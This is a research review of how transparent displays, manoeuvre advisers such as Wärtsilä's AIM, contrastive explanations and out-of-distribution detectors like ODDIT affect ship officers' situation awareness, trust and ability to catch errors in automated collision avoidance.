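For the experiment, a navigator with five years' experience built 70 traffic situations in a desktop simulator. They included head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, and some with no risk of collision. Two other navigators reviewed them for realism, complexity and likelihood. Complexity mainly meant how much room the ship had to manoeuvre. In a simple situation it could turn in any direction, while in a complex one an obstacle such as a buoy ruled out some turns.

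*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 34 navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The experiment used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity, so an even division would give only two situations for each of the eight combinations of transparency and complexity.

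The researchers measured situation awareness, mental workload (the mental effort a task demands) and task performance, recorded as the time navigators took to comprehend the system's decisions and planned actions. In Mica Endsley's widely used theory, situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. An officer reaches the first level by noticing a ship to starboard, the second by realising that it is crossing and that their own ship must give way, and the third by foreseeing where both ships will be in six minutes.

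Greater transparency improved navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. But they took longer to understand the decisions and plans when the display also showed the system's reasoning.

Complex traffic reduced situation awareness, increased workload and lengthened comprehension time, whatever the level of transparency. The exception was the second level of situation awareness, comprehension, where transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity, so navigators understood the system's reasoning better even in difficult traffic. This result is the experiment's best argument for showing the system's reasons, because in simple traffic an officer can often work out the purpose of a turn without help.

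The extra reading time matters more the later the system shows its plan. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each close at half a mile a minute, so ten more seconds of reading would bring them about 150 metres closer. That is unimportant when they are six miles apart, but if the officer has only a minute to decide, ten seconds is a sixth of the available time. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to take care when extending transparency to time-critical applications.

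The workload result may not carry over to a working bridge either. The navigators' task was to interpret what the system showed them. An officer on watch also has to look out of the window, answer the radio and follow the ship's position. A display that is manageable on its own may be too much alongside these duties.

The improvement in comprehension is also partly to be expected, because the experiment defined comprehension as understanding the system's reasoning, and the more transparent displays showed that reasoning. A navigator who can see that the system has marked one ship as the main risk should be better able to explain its plan than one who has to guess. The result is still useful, since a cluttered display could have made understanding worse. But understanding the system's reasons is only the first step towards judging whether they are good.

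### A suggested route without reasons

Andreas Madsen and colleagues started with a much simpler display and asked navigators to act on it. For *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023), they recruited seven final-year deck-officer students, all with at least two years' experience at sea. The students saw a suggested route on an ECDIS, drawn as a dotted red line through waypoints, with the other ships shown as AIS symbols. The display showed no reason for the route.

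The students played operators in charge of eight ships. When a ship's system asked for help, the student went to a full-size simulated bridge and had at least 60 seconds before a manoeuvre had to begin. The autopilot would follow the suggested route unless the student intervened. An experienced navigator had planned all the routes beforehand, but the students did not know that the system was a mock-up. In four of the eight scenarios, the suggested route would have avoided a collision, but a different route would have been better.

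Afterwards, the students rated the system by marking points on a line, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Question | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the system | 60 | 20–88 |
| Reliability | 61 | 19–98 |
| Trustworthiness | 58 | 32–71 |
| Comfort in relying on it for critical decisions | 44 | 16–75 |
| Ease of understanding how it reached a suggestion | 59 | 21–78 |
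| Understanding of how it builds its picture of the situation | 40 | 11–69 |
| Importance of understanding its reasoning | 87 | 65–100 |

The averages are rough because there were only seven students and each rating came from one question. One student rated the system's trustworthiness at 64 but their comfort in relying on it for critical decisions at 16, so a survey about trust alone would not have revealed that student's reluctance. Madsen and colleagues were surprised that average comfort was as high as 44 when half the suggestions were sub-optimal. Two students reported no misleading suggestions.

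In simple encounters, the students could usually infer the reason for a route from the traffic and the COLREGs. Five of them found this much harder when the system had to account for more than one ship. In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard, and the suggested route appeared to turn to port and pass ahead of both. It actually passed behind the first ship, then turned to port to leave more room for the second. The route was not the best one, but the students could not tell what it was meant to do, so they judged a manoeuvre that the system had not proposed.

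All seven students wanted a trial function to fast-forward the encounter and see how the manoeuvre would turn out. One proposal was for two animations, one of the suggested manoeuvre and the other of what would happen if nobody acted. Four students wanted to know which COLREGs the system had applied and why it treated the manoeuvre as correct. Three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account, and two wanted several options in order of priority. All seven also thought the system should provide information about how it builds its picture of the situation.

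These requests overlap with van de Merwe's second layer, which marks the relevant ships and the type of encounter. The most popular request, a moving preview, goes further by showing how both ships' positions change. A fixed line shows where the ship will go but leaves the officer to work out where the others will be when it gets there.

### What the later display changed

Madsen and Brandsæter then worked with van de Merwe and Park on a fuller display. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) describes its layers of labels, diagrams and simulations, which nautical students and licensed navigators tried in a simulator. The researchers measured user satisfaction and situation awareness. For the latter they used the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter pauses a simulation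 and asks participants what is happening.

Participants preferred the layers that supported projection, the third level of situation awareness. This preference fits the earlier students' wish to fast-forward the encounter. However, the layers did not improve all three levels of awareness equally, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

Madsen's slides, *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (2024), list better performance with transparency layers and improved projection among the findings, but also "Refrain from intervention when necessary". This probably means that some navigators held back when they should have taken over, which would be worrying for a system that carries out its plan unless somebody intervenes. If so, the display may have improved average results while encouraging over-reliance when the system needed correcting.

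A possible explanation is that a preview makes a plan look safer than it is. The system calculates the preview from the same information as the manoeuvre. If it assumes a ferry will keep its course, the animation will show the ferry doing so and the two ships passing safely. An officer who knows the ferry always turns at the next buoy could spot the error, but one who doesn't would find the animation reassuring. The map on the *Royal Majesty*'s radar was similarly persuasive because it used the same false position as the autopilot. A radar's own trial manoeuvre would be a somewhat better check, since at least its tracking of the ferry does not depend on the system's camera.

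### When more information did not help

Research from other fields also gives mixed results. Before running their own experiment, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir searched for controlled experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, and reported the results in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022). They found 17, more than half of them military and none about ships. The overall trend favoured transparency. Workload did not increase in most of the experiments that measured it, and it fell in some.

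The most relevant experiments asked people to accept or reject an automated system's proposals. In three of them, people with more transparent displays accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones. No experiment in the review found that decisions were less accurate with more transparent displays. This is better evidence on catching errors than the 34-navigator experiment, although most of it comes from tasks such as assigning uncrewed vehicles.

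Transparency may also lead people to check less. In one experiment in the review, airline pilots on the ground who assessed an automated planner's choices of alternative landing sites verified fewer of its plans when the display was more transparent. This saves time if the explanation makes checking unnecessary. But if pilots treat the explanation as proof, they could be misled more easily when the planner is using wrong information.

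*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, by Skraaning and Jamieson, reports three simulator studies with licensed nuclear power plant crews. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components. Van de Merwe and colleagues' review reports that crews responded faster, detected problems better and had a lower workload in these two studies. Situation awareness improved only in the second study, in which the system also explained why equipment had failed.

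In the third study, automation ran whole procedures and separate displays showed its activities. The operators' awareness and workload did not change, but they detected fewer deviations in the plant and verified less information. The review suggests that they may have struggled to watch both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays drew their attention away.

A ship's officer with an extra screen would have the same difficulty, because looking at it takes time away from the radar and the window. Van de Merwe's designs avoid this by putting the layers on the radar picture, but this adds symbols to a screen that may already be crowded. Van de Merwe's slides list both problems as limits of transparency, describing them as information that is not integrated and information that gets lost in the noise.

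An earlier review for Australia's defence science organisation, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), reached a more cautious conclusion after comparing five studies of military-style tasks. Showing the system's reasoning generally improved performance, but in two of the studies, adding further information made it worse. Only one study measured situation awareness, which improved when the display added reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when it also included uncertainty.

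Showing uncertainty also had an inconsistent effect on trust. In one study, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, while in another, showing the system's reasoning raised trust but showing uncertainty did not. Designers therefore need to test how to show uncertainty and which decisions it should affect, because they cannot assume that adding it to every item will help officers use the system better.

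The evidence has other weaknesses. Twelve of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review used people who were not experts in the task, and the number of participants ranged from 10 to 176. Results can also depend on how situation awareness is measured. One experiment found an improvement when it used SAGAT but no effect when participants rated their own awareness, and such ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness.

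Reviews of maritime research concentrate more on design. *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping* (Madsen and Kim, 2024) groups the work into strategies, visualisation and technology. Zhang and colleagues propose a display that adapts what it explains, and when, to the operator's estimated state to avoid overload. This could help with the extra time that van de Merwe and colleagues found, but the display would then also depend on estimates about the officer. If it wrongly classified an officer as overloaded, it might leave out the reason that would have exposed a bad turn. Letting officers call up the reasons themselves would be simpler, although a tired officer may not do so.

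### Understanding the system and catching its errors

The three displays in van de Merwe and colleagues' design paper show the system's reasoning but not its capability, its limitations or its current uncertainty. The planned track is a single line, and a detected vessel has a circle whether the detection is firm or doubtful. Sensor status comes closest to showing uncertainty, but a camera can work perfectly while its detector misidentifies an unusual hull. The displays also don't show what share of vessels the system usually detects or the conditions in which it works badly.

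The design also gave the system few chances to be wrong. Van de Merwe and colleagues left weather and technical failures out of the traffic situations, and the ship was never in direct conflict with more than one other vessel at a time. The later experiment measured awareness, workload and comprehension time, but not whether a navigator would have stopped a bad manoeuvre.

A navigator can understand the system's plan without noticing that it is wrong. Suppose the system labels a trawler with its nets out as an ordinary motor vessel, and plans to hold course on the assumption that the trawler will give way. A navigator could explain this plan correctly, but under Rule 18 of the COLREGs, a ship under power must generally keep clear of a vessel engaged in fishing. To catch the error, the navigator has to compare the label with what the trawler is doing. Showing the label makes this comparison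 possible, which is an advantage over showing only the route.

Madsen and colleagues' 2023 study did include bad suggestions, but every student saw the same minimal display, so it could not show whether more information would have helped them reject those suggestions. A better test would give some navigators only the plan and others the plan with its reasons, and include errors with known causes, such as a missed vessel or a wrong classification. It would need to count unnecessary interventions as well as missed ones, because navigators who had merely become more suspicious would interrupt good manoeuvres too.

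Such a test should also use explanations from a working system. Designers wrote the reasoning in the researchers' example displays and could make it match the manoeuvre exactly. A neural network does not produce a list of reasons that an officer can read, and a program that adds one afterwards may give a plausible reason that had little to do with the network's output.

Van de Merwe's slides leave open whether the supervisor has to detect that conditions have moved outside the system's operational envelope or the system has to report it. The supervisor would have difficulty detecting this with these displays, because none of them shows where the envelope ends.

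## Manoeuvre advisers: what officers make of the advice and the reasons given

Navigators who tried a commercial manoeuvre adviser in a Swedish simulator liked it, although they thought some of its suggestions were unsuitable for real traffic. They mostly used it to check plans they had already made, and they wanted to know how it arrived at its suggestions. Researchers in Norway and Belgium have since tested advice that comes with reasons. Officers found the reasons understandable and often useful, but neither group of researchers tested whether reasons help officers spot bad advice.

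### The adviser and the simulator

In *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (2022), Weber, Aylward and colleagues studied Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), made by the marine equipment company Wärtsilä. They installed it on three simulated bridges at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg.

AIM uses the ship's planned route, its turning and stopping ability, the chart, and the position, course and speed of other vessels. It assumes those vessels will keep their course and speed. If one of them is due to pass too close within a set time, AIM marks it in red and suggests a change of course or speed. In the study, these limits were half a nautical mile and 24 minutes. The main suggestion is the manoeuvre an autonomous ship would make, but the officer can also open alternatives. A "play ahead" function shows where the ships would be if the officer followed a suggestion.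 If the officer accepts a new course and the autopilot is following the route, the ship turns automatically.

The participants were 19 Swedish men. Seven were in the final year of a master mariner degree, and the rest included ships' officers, pilots and instructors. Fifteen felt positive about this kind of support and four were neutral, so the group was probably more receptive than an average crew.

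They took part in groups of three, each person in charge of one ship (Alpha, Bravo or Charlie) in the same traffic. Before each 25-minute exercise, they had about ten minutes to write down which ship they would manoeuvre for, what they would do and what they expected the other two ships to do. Each person sailed three scenarios, some with AIM and some without.

The navigators and AIM picked the same main ship to avoid in 79 per cent of cases, and 73 per cent of the written plans resembled AIM's main suggestion. The second figure is generous because it includes 23 of the 55 plans that involved the same type of manoeuvre but later and larger. Only 17 plans were virtually the same as the suggestion. The report is inconsistent about whether participants could see AIM while they wrote their plans. If they could, the advice may have produced some of the agreement.

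### A turn to port with a ship ahead

The clearest disagreement arose in a scenario off Halland, on Sweden's west coast. Alpha, with land to starboard, was overtaking Charlie, about 3 miles away. Bravo was approaching head-on from 12 miles away. AIM's main suggestion for Alpha was a turn to port.

Rule 14 of the COLREGs requires two ships meeting head-on to turn to starboard, so that they pass port side to port side. AIM suggested a starboard turn to Bravo. Because the ships were facing each other, a port turn by one and a starboard turn by the other would have taken both towards the same side. Weber and colleagues warn that this could have created a new crossing situation.

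The suggestion could be defended, because it kept Alpha away from the land and from Charlie, and at 12 miles it is debatable whether Rule 14 applied yet. The researchers thought it might count as good seamanship, the practical judgement that the COLREGs expect of officers. But only one participant had considered it. Most of those on Alpha seem to have counted on Bravo to turn far enough to starboard to leave them room to overtake Charlie on its port side. That plan may break the rules, and it works only if the officer on Bravo has the same idea.

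A manoeuvre that looks safe on one bridge can therefore be dangerous if it surprises the officer on another. In only 51 per cent of cases, AIM's main suggestion for a ship matched what the other navigators expected that ship to do. People were not much easier to predict, as the navigators' expectations of what other participants would do were right or nearly right in 62 per cent of cases.

AIM's handling of the duty to "stand on" also confused some participants. When one ship has to give way to another, the second must normally keep its course and speed so that the first can plan around it. In some exercises Charlie had only this duty, yet AIM still displayed a manoeuvre. In the scenario off Fehmarn, the manoeuvre was to keep the same course and speed for at least 15 minutes and then make a change. Weber and colleagues interpret the change as a last resort in case the other ships failed to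 give way, but some participants couldn't see why AIM was suggesting anything. Others mistook a full-circle turn among the alternatives for an ordinary option, because nothing marked it as an emergency manoeuvre. Labels such as "only if the other ship does not give way" for the later change and "emergency" for the full-circle turn would have prevented these misunderstandings.

When a ship had to stand on for one vessel and give way to another, AIM disregarded the duty to stand on and planned to give way. The suggested route avoided both vessels as long as they kept their course and speed. That assumption is weak here, because the first vessel is supposed to give way by manoeuvring.

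### What the navigators could not see

Wärtsilä did not disclose the algorithm in any detail, so the researchers too had to guess at some of its reasoning. They suspected that AIM had treated Charlie as Alpha's main problem because Charlie was nearer than Bravo, although Alpha would have met both at about the same time. They also did not know how AIM ranks its suggestions.

Published descriptions differ on whether the program learns. Wärtsilä's *The evolving intelligence behind smart navigation* describes a function that tries all possible manoeuvres and picks the best. According to The Maritime Executive's *A smart assistant on board*, AIM "learns and replicates human-like decision-making". A program could do both, but an officer cannot tell from these descriptions which parts, if any, are learned.

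The navigators understood that AIM projects other ships forward in straight lines, but the display did not warn them when that projection was likely to be wrong. Off Halland, Charlie had to give way to Bravo and would probably turn to starboard, but AIM's advice to Alpha was based on Charlie holding its course. The program calculated its own ship's conflict with each of the other ships, but not the conflicts between those ships.

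AIM also gave a definite classification in a case the navigators found doubtful. In a scenario off the Danish island of Anholt, Alpha's approach to Bravo was on the borderline between crossing and overtaking. AIM classed it as a crossing in which Bravo had to give way. Several navigators on Alpha thought they were overtaking and had to keep clear, as an officer in doubt must assume under Rule 13. Some on Bravo also thought Alpha was overtaking. If Alpha's officer had trusted AIM's classification while Bravo's officer thought Alpha was overtaking, each would have waited for the other to give way. If AIM had indicated that the classification was borderline, both officers would have had a reason to be careful.

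The settings, such as the warning time, also affect the advice. Suppose a ship travelling at 12 knots has to pass half a mile from a fixed point dead ahead. It needs to turn 6 degrees if it acts 24 minutes before reaching the point, but about 25 degrees if it waits until 6 minutes before. Rule 8 calls for action that is both early and large enough for the other ship to notice, and a long warning time makes the action earlier but smaller. Weber and colleagues chose 24 minutes partly so that a suggestion would appear at the start of a short exercise. An officer who takes over a watch without checking this setting might assume that a small early turn is based only on the traffic.

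For technical reasons, AIM received no radar data in the simulator and relied on AIS. This made no difference there, because all three ships broadcast their positions. At sea, an adviser that relied on AIS without radar would not account for a fishing boat that had no AIS. AIM's check for charted dangers within a tenth of a mile on either side of a suggested route would also miss the boat, because it would not be on the chart.

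### Using the advice and setting it aside

*Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) analysed the group interviews held after the exercises. The navigators described AIM as a "buddy", a "consultant" and a "thought checker". They made a plan and then checked it against AIM's advice. They valued the play-ahead function most, because it let them see how a manoeuvre might unfold and when they could return to their route.

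First impressions mattered a great deal. Navigators usually dismissed AIM quickly if an early suggestion conflicted with their plan, and some regarded it as potentially dangerous. Those whose plans AIM had confirmed early on were more tolerant of later disagreements. The order in which suggestions arrive is a poor basis for deciding when to rely on an adviser. If two suggestions in ten are bad, an officer may ignore the eight good ones after seeing a bad one first, or follow the bad ones if they come last.

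Agreement between an officer and the program is also weaker evidence that the advice is sound than it seems. With only three ships and clear rules, a competent navigator and a rule-based program will often reach the same answer. If both used the same AIS data, they will also share any error in it. One participant guessed that an officer could rely on AIM eight times out of ten, but nobody had measured this.

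The navigators said they would use AIM more in quiet waters, to plan ahead, which would give them time to check its advice. They would use it less in busy traffic, where they preferred the radar and the view from the window, even though they would have more ships to track there.

The evidence on how much AIM changed what navigators did is rough. Weber and colleagues judged that it had probably influenced 11 of 29 runs, in which the ship's track followed AIM instead of the navigator's original plan. They saw no influence in 16, defined as runs in which the navigator carried out a plan that matched none of AIM's suggestions. But when they compared plans with AIM's main suggestion, only 15 plans lacked a match across all the runs, with and without AIM, so the two counts cannot both be right. There were also too few runs to show whether ships with AIM passed one another more safely.

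The researchers were puzzled that people liked such a limited tool so much. They liked it partly because it was easy to use, which participants considered rare on a ship's bridge. It may also have been enough that the tool was useful as a second opinion. All seven students in Madsen and colleagues' simulator study thought such a system would be helpful on board, although half its suggestions had been sub-optimal, and one called it a good "starting point".

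Despite this goodwill, the Chalmers participants feared that less skilled officers would rely on the adviser to save themselves effort, and they did not want manufacturers to market advisers to inexperienced, tired or poorly trained officers. Those are also the officers most likely to want the help. Most participants thought that knowledge of the COLREGs might matter even more with an adviser on the bridge, which bears on how officers are trained.

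### Explaining a route by comparing it with another

Several Chalmers participants called AIM a "black box" and wanted to know why it made a suggestion. Jose and colleagues developed explanations that compare the proposed route with another one, drawing on research showing that people who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind. An officer who asks why the system suggests turning to starboard may want to know why it didn't suggest slowing down.

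Their method works with a planner that simulates many combinations of course and speed and predicts how close each would bring the ship to others. The planner gives each possible route a penalty score, which is the sum of seven parts. One part covers the risk of collision, two concern the COLREGs, and four penalise departures from the planned course and speed and changes from the previous ones. The planner chooses the route with the lowest score and repeats the calculation every five seconds.

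The explanation program then compares the proposed route with two alternatives. One is always the original route. The other is the lowest-cost route with a feature that an officer might prefer, such as a port turn or a lower speed. In the study, the researchers chose this feature for each scenario. For each comparison, the program finds the part of the cost on which the proposed route improves most on the alternative. If f is one part of the cost, P the proposed route and A the alternative, this is the f for which f(A) − f(P) is largest. The program reports it as something an officer can recognise, such as a passing distance or the number of a COLREGs rule.

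The costs in the following table are invented, and they group the seven parts into four. They describe a ship that meets another head-on.

| Part of the cost | Turn to starboard (proposed) | Turn to port | Slow down | Original route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of collision | 10 | 25 | 30 | 80 |
| Breaking the COLREGs | 0 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Departing from the plan | 20 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Changing course or speed | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
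| Total | 40 | 85 | 41 | 110 |

The starboard turn beats the port turn by 15 points on collision risk and 40 on the COLREGs, so the explanation cites Rule 14. It beats the original route by 70 points on collision risk and 30 on the COLREGs, so the explanation for that comparison gives the passing distances.

This method takes the reason from the numbers the planner used to make its choice, so the reason is a true account of that choice. But the method needs a planner whose costs are separate and meaningful, so it would not work directly on an adviser that had learned its manoeuvres from examples.

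The explanation also leaves out how close the decision was. The starboard turn is 20 points better than slowing down on collision risk, so the officer would again see a passing distance. But the turn is worse on two other parts of the cost, and the totals are almost equal, at 40 and 41. The explanation makes the turn look clearly better, and an officer with a good reason to slow down would benefit from seeing the small difference.

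### Four officers and one unpopular proposal

Jose and colleagues tried the explanations on four experienced mariners who held or had held certificates for senior deck officers. Each watched videos of four encounters involving an 8-metre boat in calm water and decided whether to accept the planner's proposal. They could pause and rewind.

All four officers accepted the first two proposals, which each involved only one other vessel. In the third encounter, two vessels approached head-on, and three officers declined the proposal. They wanted to communicate with the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that broke one of the COLREGs. The other officer accepted, and said that the comparison with an alternative route made the decision easier. In the fourth encounter, with two crossing vessels, three officers accepted and one declined.

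The officers gave the explanations good ratings overall. They liked having an alternative to compare, and three of the four wanted to choose it themselves. They were less sure that the information was enough to decide whether to accept a proposal. Their answers suggested that explanations added to their workload. One officer paid little attention to them in the first encounter because the route was clear from the picture, while another thought they could speed up reactions in complex traffic. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on request.

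These are four people's opinions of a new tool, and the researchers acknowledge that its novelty may have improved the ratings. Nobody saw the encounters without explanations, so the study can't show that the explanations changed any decision. The pause button also made reading the explanations less demanding than it would be on watch, where the ships keep moving while an officer reads.

### Why officers turn advice down

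The three officers who declined the third proposal wanted to agree on a manoeuvre with the other vessels. The planner could not offer that option, and a better explanation of its proposal would not have supplied it. Agreeing on a manoeuvre isn't always wise. Weber and colleagues point out that official guidance warns against using radio to avoid collisions, and that investigators still find many collisions in which someone was trying to use it that way. Participants in Weber and colleagues' own exercises had access to a radio but almost never used it.

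Other reasons concern timing. The Chalmers navigators often planned the same type of manoeuvre as AIM but wanted to wait and see how the situation developed. Two students in Madsen and colleagues' study, however, thought the system should start its manoeuvre sooner. An adviser that offered the same turn at two different times might satisfy both groups, and the officers in Jose and colleagues' study asked for alternatives with different passing distances and times.

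Experienced navigators also think about what could go wrong after the turn. One Chalmers participant said that an officer who followed AIM could end up in a situation that was impossible to handle, and gave engine failure as an example of what navigators plan for. A route that passes half a mile from another ship may be safe while the engine works but leave no way out if the engine stops.

Weather may also affect whether officers accept the advice. A seafarer quoted in Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves of over 4 metres unless it took the same bad-weather route as other ships. Weber and colleagues do not list waves among AIM's inputs. An officer might therefore reject a turn that keeps clear of traffic if it would make the ship roll heavily.

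In all these cases, the officer knows or cares about something the calculation omits. Acceptance rates alone do not show these reasons, so researchers have to ask officers for them. An adviser could also record an officer's reason for declining its advice.

### The Antwerp survey

In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) asked a larger group about a different kind of explanation. They recruited professionals and nautical students through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network. Of the 166 people who opened the online survey, 66 completed it, and about half of them were captains or officers of the watch.

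Respondents imagined that they were the master and had just arrived on the bridge after a late call from the officer of the watch. They saw pictures of the traffic and wrote down what they noticed and would do. They then saw the same pictures with the decision of a "maritime assistant" and scores for how important rudder and speed were to that decision. The first scenario was a clear encounter. The second added four vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy. The researchers made the pictures themselves and matched each decision to the correct answer, without using a working assistant. The group's earlier paper, *From Sea to System* (Jirak, Maes and colleagues, 2025), describes a previous version of the design.

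An officer learns less from an importance score than from Jose and colleagues' comparisons. If rudder scores 0.8 and speed 0.2, the officer learns that the decision was mainly about steering, which is already obvious from a recommendation to turn. The scores don't show which ship made the turn necessary, which rule applies or how far apart the ships will pass. Respondents reported little difficulty understanding the output, but that may be because it contains so little information.

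Trust ratings were almost identical after the clear and the ambiguous scenario (p = 0.936). Respondents tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but they were neutral on statements that it deserved confidence. The assistant's advice was correct in both scenarios, so respondents had no reason to rate it lower in either, and the similar ratings do not show that people would trust it equally in easy and difficult traffic. Everybody saw the advice and the importance scores together, so the survey does not isolate the effect of the explanations.

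Most respondents said that they had not changed their decision after seeing the assistant, although responses shifted slightly towards changing it in the ambiguous scenario. Few had anything to correct, because most of their own answers already matched the expected ones, so the result is not good evidence of reluctance to take advice. Measuring reluctance would require cases in which the respondent was wrong and the assistant was right.

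In written comments, respondents hoped that an assistant would save time and give young officers confidence. They also feared over-reliance. One wrote that "the OOW [officer of the watch] would stop thinking by himself", and another worried that "Junior officers no longer learn to judge traffic situations by their own". Junior officers therefore appear to stand to benefit most from an assistant, but also to be most at risk from relying on it. Showing the assistant's answer only after the officer has entered a plan, as the survey did, might preserve some practice in judging traffic, but it would take time that an officer in a close encounter may not have.

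Several respondents also pointed out that the assistant can apply the rules correctly and still give the wrong advice if a sensor fails or somebody jams or imitates the satellite signals.

### Sound reasons for an unsafe route

Neither kind of explanation would reveal that problem, because both describe how a decision follows from the inputs, not whether the inputs are correct. Jose and colleagues gave their planner perfect knowledge of the other vessels' positions, and the Antwerp respondents saw only correct advice. Officers in both studies could judge whether a reason made sense, but neither study tested whether they would notice a sensible reason based on wrong data.

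The two crossing ships in the earlier example will collide if the second is making 12 knots, but they appear to pass 0.64 miles apart if its speed is taken to be 10. An adviser given the lower speed and using the half-mile limit used at Chalmers finds no conflict and suggests nothing.

The officer would also have no explanation to question, because Jose and colleagues' program produces one only when the planner first departs from the planned course or speed. Nor would it produce one if the second ship were missing from the data altogether. If the officer could ask why the adviser was keeping its course, a truthful answer would be that turning would take the ship off its route unnecessarily, which is correct according to how the planner scored the two options.

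The officer could find the error by checking the radar or taking compass bearings of the other ship. Jose and colleagues' display lacked the radar plotting tools, electronic chart and live camera picture that a navigator normally uses for such checks. They suggest this is one reason the officers were unsure they had enough information.

An explanation could at least show the officer which input matters most and so what to check first. In this example, the calculated passing distance falls below half a mile if the second ship is making more than about 10.4 knots. The display could show that figure next to the 10 knots the adviser had assumed and the source of that speed. The officer would then see that an error of less than half a knot could change the advice.

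## Aids that recognise their limits and call the officer

The displays and explanations described so far leave the officer to notice when an aid is working from bad data or in conditions it cannot handle. Murray and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the system should check for this itself and call a person in time. Regulators could then approve a system that fails in some situations, provided it reliably detects them and a person can take over. The proposal concerns autonomous ships with operators ashore, but an officer who relies on a camera system or a manoeuvre adviser needs the same warning.

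### Written limits and measured uncertainty

The proposal starts with an operational envelope, which for a camera system might require at least two miles of visibility, waves below three metres and no more than ten vessels within six miles. Murray and colleagues think that written rules are probably the best way to detect that a limit is approaching. The program then calls the operator or, failing that, puts the ship into a state of minimum risk.

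Such rules need reliable measurements. Taylor and colleagues' programs could not reliably detect fog in camera images, so a visibility limit would need another source of information. The rules also cover only the conditions their designers anticipated.

Murray and colleagues therefore also want the system to call the officer when a learned model is very uncertain. Some uncertainty comes from noise in the data. A distant boat three pixels long may look like a wave, however much training the model has had. Other uncertainty comes from a lack of training examples. The difference matters to an officer because coming closer may show whether the three pixels are a boat or a wave, but a model trained without pictures of half-sunken barges may be as uncertain about one at half a mile as at two.

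One suggested way to estimate the uncertainty that comes from missing training examples is Monte Carlo dropout. The program analyses the same picture several times, each time leaving out a random selection of the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If five passes give scores for "ship" of 0.90, 0.88, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.92, the answer hardly depends on which weights are left out. Scores of 0.99, 0.45, 0.80, 0.25 and 0.91 would be a reason to call the officer, although their average of 0.68 might be high enough to put an ordinary box on the screen. The method fails when all the passes make the same mistake, for example if each one classes a reflection as a ship.

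Murray and colleagues did not test any of this. They recommend extensive testing of how well models identify their own limits, and later researchers have begun to do some of this testing.

### How ODDIT flags an unfamiliar state

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data used to train the model, so the model's performance on it is unknown. One way to flag such inputs is to convert each camera picture into a list of numbers that summarises its content, then measure how far that list is from the lists for pictures taken on earlier voyages. Another is to use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. It learns to rebuild data like its training data well but usually rebuilds other data badly, so a large error suggests that the input is out-of-distribution.

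Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025), in *Digital Twin-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*, applied the second method to a vessel's own motion. Their program, ODDIT, receives the vessel's speed, rate of turn, heading, rudder angle and similar values once a second. A first network uses the last 60 seconds to predict the next 60. An autoencoder then compresses each predicted state to eight numbers and rebuilds it. The program measures the difference as a reconstruction error:

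RE = √Σ(Sᵢ − Yᵢ)²

Here Sᵢ is a predicted value and Yᵢ is the rebuilt one. ODDIT flags a state when its error exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at the average error in training plus three standard deviations. If training errors averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the threshold would be 0.16, and ODDIT would flag a state with an error of 0.21.

Both networks learn only from normal runs, which is the method's main attraction because nobody can collect examples of every possible fault. But the method can flag a harmless state because it is unfamiliar, and it can miss a danger that arises in familiar conditions. ODDIT has no data on other ships, so it would not flag a steady course towards a collision.

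### Tests on five simulated vessels

Isaku and colleagues tested ODDIT on computer models of a 160-metre cargo ship, a 175-metre container ship, a small uncrewed surface craft and two underwater vehicles. They introduced two-minute disturbances and measured how many normal states ODDIT wrongly flagged when its threshold was low enough to catch about 95 per cent of the abnormal ones. The ranges in the table cover different levels of noise or different normal rudder angles.

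| Disturbance | Vessel model | Normal states wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy position data | Cargo ship | 8–17% |
| Noisy position data | Surface craft and underwater vehicles | 1–6% |
| Extreme rudder angles | Cargo ship | 1–35% |
| Extreme rudder angles | Container ship | 11–32% |
| Extreme rudder angles | Smaller underwater vehicle | 2–29% |
| Stronger current | Surface craft and underwater vehicles | 0.01–0.3% |

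The nearly perfect results for currents come only from the small craft, because the models of the two large ships did not include currents. A sudden current also changes several motions at once, which makes it easy to recognise. A much simpler check, which compared predicted and actual motion, did about as well.

ODDIT did worst with both large ships when their normal manoeuvres used 30 degrees of rudder. It wrongly flagged about a third of normal states, which Isaku and colleagues suggest is because sharp turns resemble faults. An officer may order such a turn to avoid a collision, so needless alerts would be most frequent when the officer is busiest.

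These rates also overstate the program's performance, because the researchers found the 95 per cent threshold knowing which test states were abnormal. A program on a ship has to use the threshold from training, and the published rates do not show how well that threshold performs or how many seconds of warning an operator would get. A fault that starts suddenly cannot affect the 60-second forecast until its effects appear in the incoming data.

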